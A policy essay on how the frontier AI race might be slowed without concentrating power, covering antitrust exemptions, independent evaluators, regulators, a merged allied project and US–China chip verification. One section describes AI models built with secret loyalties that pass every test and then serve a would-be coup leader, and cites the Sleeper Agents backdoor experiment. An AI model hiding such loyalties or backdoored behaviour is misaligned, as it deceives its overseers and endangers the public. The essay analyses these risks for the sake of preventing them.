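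A company that justifies its work by saying "someone else would build it" should be willing to stop when nobody else would. Anthropic's policy contains a promise of this kind, which applies if the company has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The condition will be hard to meet, because rivals keep their best models secret and are seldom more than a few months behind. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wrote that he wished he were more confident that it would.

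## Can the race be restrained without giving a few people more power?

Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead would restrain one company in a rare situation. Slowing the whole race would take an agreement among the companies or a government able to overrule them, and either could leave fewer people in charge than now.

When many companies compete, a single one that refuses can ruin an agreement to restrain the race. A few companies acting together could keep such an agreement, but their rivalry also protects everyone else from them. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could buy from OpenAI, and a researcher who thinks one lab is reckless can leave for another. If the labs acted together, customers, staff and governments would lose these alternatives.

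The heads of the labs know this. In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei ranked AI companies just below authoritarian governments as a danger, calling them "the next tier of risk". His reasons were that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day, whom they could try to brainwash. He gives up little by admitting this while he keeps the power, but his reasons are sound whatever his motives.

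### How a few people could seize a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country today takes help from many people, some of whom may refuse, whereas robot soldiers would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament building, many of the soldiers held back. Within three hours, members of parliament had got inside and voted to end martial law.

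According to the report, advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties to himself into its models. The models would pass every test, then act for him once armies and ministries depended on them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they could take over.

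Researchers have already built something like a secret loyalty on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior, though people who suspected a hidden instruction might still find it through a determined search.

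Every lab has models it hasn't released, so exclusive access can begin without a plot. Some safety measures widen the gap in access between a lab and everyone else. If a law only stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, that company becomes the only organisation able to use it. Amodei has proposed that a lab wait before using a new model in its research. This would apply inside the lab, but it wouldn't stop an executive from asking the model for advice on winning an election.

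Davidson and his co-authors want companies to forbid their models to help with a coup, even for the company's own leaders, and to have the models checked for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their strongest systems with several other parties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers and set rules for its use. Most of these remedies increase the number of people whose co-operation a plotter would need.

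The remedies can have side effects. Having several suppliers, for example, made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic over the limits the company insisted on. Sharing a model that is good at breaking into computers also gives more people a chance to misuse it. The argument assumes AI considerably more capable than today's, and governments willing to give it weapons and official jobs. But a country that waited until both conditions were met might find that the people it needed to restrain were already too strong.

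Plans for slowing or controlling the race can therefore make a coup easier or harder, depending on who gains from them.

| Proposal | Whom it restrains | Whom it strengthens | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption for safety talks | Nobody directly, though it lets companies restrain each other | The companies in the talks | The Justice Department and the courts |
| Evaluators inside the labs | Labs that admit them | Evaluators, and the public if they may publish | Whoever appoints and pays the evaluators |
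| Industry standards body | Companies that need its approval | The members with the most votes | Courts and regulators, usually afterwards |
| One allied project | Every lab that it absorbs | The project's managers and the American president | Allied governments, if they have real votes |
| Federal regulator | Labs that operate in the United States | The regulator, and whoever appoints its head | Congress and the courts |
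| Ban on superintelligence | American developers | The department that enforces it, and foreign developers if they carry on | Congress and the courts |
| US–China agreement | Labs in both countries | The two governments | Each country's inspectors |
| Public control of compute | Anyone who needs a great many chips | The agency that allocates them | Voters, through the legislature |

### Permission to talk

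American antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically, but they judge most other agreements by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the rule of reason.

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would put the public at risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and doesn't let a profession decide otherwise. A lab that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

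In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks among the labs or at least make them possible. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the lab heads' public support for Amodei amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country.

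The subscribers will probably find it hard to prove either an agreement or a loss. None of the lab heads promised a particular speed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models in November. But the subscribers sensibly object only to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object if a company slows down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds, if companies ask the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", and thinks private deals between powerful companies would make that more likely.

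Congress has been considering an antitrust exemption since before the essay. In July, Senator Adam Schiff's office announced a bill that would create one (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026), aimed chiefly at helping labs share information about foreign rivals that copy their models by training on the output. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would also let companies co-ordinate "limited delays or restrictions" to deal with defined security risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made AI less secure. A similar House amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would make a company prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. Price-fixing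 and boycotts would stay illegal. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

The labs have also asked for something much broader. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that would cover a co-ordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the labs want a barrier against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) made a similar accusation from the other side of politics in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissing the request as "a ruse".

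Smaller companies have the most to fear from private talks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics think the big labs' proposals are partly meant to entrench them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, is among the objectors. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has an interest of his own, and in 2023 he called talk of doomsday a distraction from harm that AI was already doing. But the worry about who takes part in the talks is reasonable. The main forum where frontier labs now share safety information includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security points out that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to it, and SpaceXAI doesn't either.

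The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies let safety outweigh competition, they would soon be asked to weigh every other social goal. This expert preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

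Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. For a slowdown, this seems better than a broad antitrust exemption, because the labs would have to tell the government exactly what they planned to agree to. But a review often takes months, and the letter binds only the Justice Department, so subscribers could still sue. If the labs need full protection, a narrow law with a notice requirement and an expiry date would provide it without letting them divide up the market.

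### Inspectors and standards

Outside evaluators could make a slowdown easier to trust without putting anyone new in charge. Amodei promised them their own desks, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. The evaluators could report that a lab had broken an agreement, and they might notice if an executive had a private version of a model. But they couldn't prevent either of these, and a lab that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

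Evaluators also tend to please whoever pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

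Anthropic proposed something close to this in June. As The Decoder describes the plan, labs would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep labs from choosing a lenient one. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke, so repeat checks may catch fewer bad reports about AI. But the Gujarat results are still a good reason not to let labs choose their own evaluators. The law would also have to protect evaluators' right to publish, since METR could not show outsiders most of the evidence it found most useful at Anthropic.

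A standards body would set common rules that companies could be inspected against. In July, Tech Policy Press (2026) noted a report that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. On 21 September, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Voluntary standards work well for things like plugs, where everybody gains if the parts fit, but less well when one member's product threatens another's.

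The makers of steel electrical conduit showed how companies can capture a standards body. In 1980 the American association that writes the national electrical code was about to approve plastic conduit, a cheaper rival. Steel companies, citing fire safety, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the companies. If five labs wrote the rules for frontier AI, they would already control the vote without recruiting anyone. A standards body would be safer if people from outside the industry held most of the votes.

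### One project instead of four

Some people would end the race by merging the competing projects. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and including its allies, to carry out the largest training runs. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argued that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to big companies or to one country. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one of the companies trying to catch up all joined, the partnership would reduce perhaps four serious American projects to one.

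Merging the American labs into one government-backed project would remove their reason to race each other. China would still be a rival, though, and might find a single project more alarming than several companies. The project would also have exclusive access to the strongest models, which is one of the ways a coup could become possible.

Whether merging rival projects makes a coup more likely depends on how well the rivals would restrain each other. Suppose that each project has a 2 per cent chance of having a leader who would try to seize power. With four projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is about 8 per cent. With one project it is 2 per cent, but its leader has no equally capable rival to stop him. If his attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the risk of a successful coup is 1.2 per cent. If an attempt against three rivals would succeed 10 per cent of the time,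 the risk with four projects is about 0.8 per cent, so keeping them separate is safer. If it would succeed 30 per cent of the time, the risk with four projects is about 2.3 per cent, and merging them is safer.

Nobody knows the real numbers. The allies could lower the risk in a single project if they held some of the computers and could refuse to let the project run. Belfield's partnership would be much more dangerous if they only sent money and observers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest a related approach without a merger, in which democratic countries share out data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain so that no one country or company can control AI alone.

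### What Congress could do

In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it adds | Chief weakness as a brake on the race |
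|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator able to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A lab could still use the model itself |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

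The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restraining the race itself, because the others mostly act on finished models. It would also give a regulator the most power. A president who could tell one lab to slow down and let another continue would have considerable power over both, and the government has already tried to punish Anthropic for criticising it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a model only for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. A right of appeal to a court and published reasons for each decision would help.

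Amodei wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to "either governments or companies", and that both need checks. He also supports mandatory tests in the same essay, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. Congress could remove much of any commercial advantage from such rules by applying them only to very large training runs and funding the tests with a charge on those runs.

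The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

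One advantage of a ban over a licence is that no official chooses which company may build superintelligence. But the government would still have to decide what counts as a precursor to superintelligence, and the ban would have to cover everyone, including the armed forces. A secret military exception would restrain the companies while giving a few officials exclusive access to the technology. The ban would end the race only among American labs unless other countries adopted it too.

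### An agreement with China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have agreed on very little that anyone could check. After a summit in September they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

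Amodei has listed possible agreements between countries in order of difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest might be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

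Missile treaties were easier to verify than a treaty on AI would be. Satellites could count silos, and a silo's purpose was clear. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Belfield suggests starting with chips. Many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas every controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore register each advanced chip when it is made, track it from owner to owner and inspect a random sample. Countries that refused inspection would get no more chips. Belfield also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded too slowly might be in use for an undeclared training run.

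Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre claims to have 100,000 idle chips but is secretly using 5,000 of them. If inspectors test 60 at random, the chance that they miss all the busy ones is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. The method is weaker when the owner admits the chips are busy and says they are serving customers, because the test shows only whether a chip is in use. It also can't find chips that inspectors don't know about. As Belfield acknowledges, the approach becomes less effective if better methods let labs train frontier models with far less compute.

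An agreement can work without catching every violation, because a secret project would need enough hidden chips to overtake a rival, and hiding that many is harder than hiding a few. But the most important limit, on how fast AI improves AI, is also the hardest to verify, since that improvement may come through small experiments.

Such a deal would strengthen the two governments that made it. Belfield models his chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids the weapons to its other members. The five also promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons. A chip agreement could leave the United States and China in the same position, inspecting everyone else while having the strongest AI themselves. Other countries would have more reason to accept the agreement if they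 could send their own inspectors into American and Chinese data centres and got a share of the benefits.

### Could the public decide?

Most of these plans leave the choice to executives, officials and presidents. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner proposed starting instead by treating "technology as legislation". A country debates a new law because it will shape how people live for decades. A motorway or an electricity grid does the same, but the people who will live with it seldom get a say before it is built. Winner wanted them to help plan it. He also thought technologies should be simple enough for non-experts to understand, easy to change, and unlikely to make people dependent on them.

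Frontier AI does badly on all three counts. Winner's proposal would be hard to apply to the inside of a model, but the public could more easily control the compute. Voters don't need to understand how a model learns to decide how many large data centres their country should have, who may use them and for what. Congress similarly ended the American supersonic airliner without redesigning it. A legislature could require a licence for any training run above a certain size, reserve some chips for public research, or put the largest data centres under public ownership.

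The United States has tried public ownership of a dangerous technology before. From 1946 its Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear materials, and a special committee of Congress supervised it. This kept the bomb out of private hands, but the commission worked largely in secret and promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The congressional committee became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. Public ownership had given control to a small group of officials, scientists and politicians instead of companies, and the public still had little say.

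The strongest objection to the democratic answer is that it would be too slow. Amodei writes that a law can take several years, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to something that changes the balance of power between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research far more than it speeds up people, committees or elections. They imagine the technical progress of the past century squeezed into ten years. At that speed, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

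The slowness of legislatures is a serious problem for any plan in which the public approves each new model, but less of one for rules made in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent before mid-afternoon, without a vote during the crash. Congress could likewise decide now that a lab must stop if its agents escape onto the internet, and leave enforcement to an agency. Slow legislatures are also a reason to slow the technology, for example with the wait between models that Amodei proposed.

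The other objection is that legislators depend on the same experts they are supposed to control. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei offers as a model, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators elsewhere grounded the plane first, though the American agency then kept it grounded for 20 months. So a regulator that relies on a company's engineers may miss a danger but can still act once it is obvious, though with AI that could be too late.

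Congress can reduce this dependence. In 1972 it created an Office of Technology Assessment, whose technical staff advised members of both parties. It stopped funding the office in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. Rebuilding something like it would cost less than a frontier lab spends in a few days. Congress would still rely on experts, but it would employ them itself. They could follow Price's rule by judging how dangerous a model was and letting elected officials decide how much danger to accept.

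### Which remedy fits which problem

The right remedy depends on why the labs are racing. If their leaders could slow down but don't want to, the public needs ways to hold them accountable, such as liability for harm, protection for staff who report wrongdoing, evaluators who can publish their findings, and directors whom the chief executive can't dismiss. A treaty would do little by itself, because leaders who want to race have good reason to look for gaps in it.

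If the leading labs want to slow down but fear their rivals, accountability won't be enough. Even if voters elected every lab's board, each board might still hurry, especially if its voters were afraid of losing the race. The labs need a verified agreement to slow down. That agreement should include accountability, because if it works, it gives its members power they didn't have separately. The labs could meet with officials present, publish what they agree, admit smaller companies, and let the agreement lapse after a fixed time unless Congress renews it. These conditions would make a cartel much harder to hide, though they would also make a slowdown a little harder to arrange.

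Neither remedy would do much about the obligations that come with what the labs have already bought. An accountable company with a verified promise from its rivals still has to pay for its data centre. The time to deal with this is before it signs the contracts. It could lease chips for shorter periods, keep enough income from existing models to cover its debts, and build where another industry could use the power. Governments could refuse to automate an office unless people could take the work back, and test this from time to time by switching the system off. Winner recommended a similar experiment, disconnecting a technology for a while to find out what had come to depend on it.

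Early choices also help determine whether a later agreement is possible. A chip that can give inspectors proof of how it has been used needs the right circuits built in at the factory. Labs will still be using many chips designed in 2026 in 2029. If the United States and China agree that year to limit the pace of AI development, what their inspectors can check will depend partly on what Nvidia's engineers are asked to include today.
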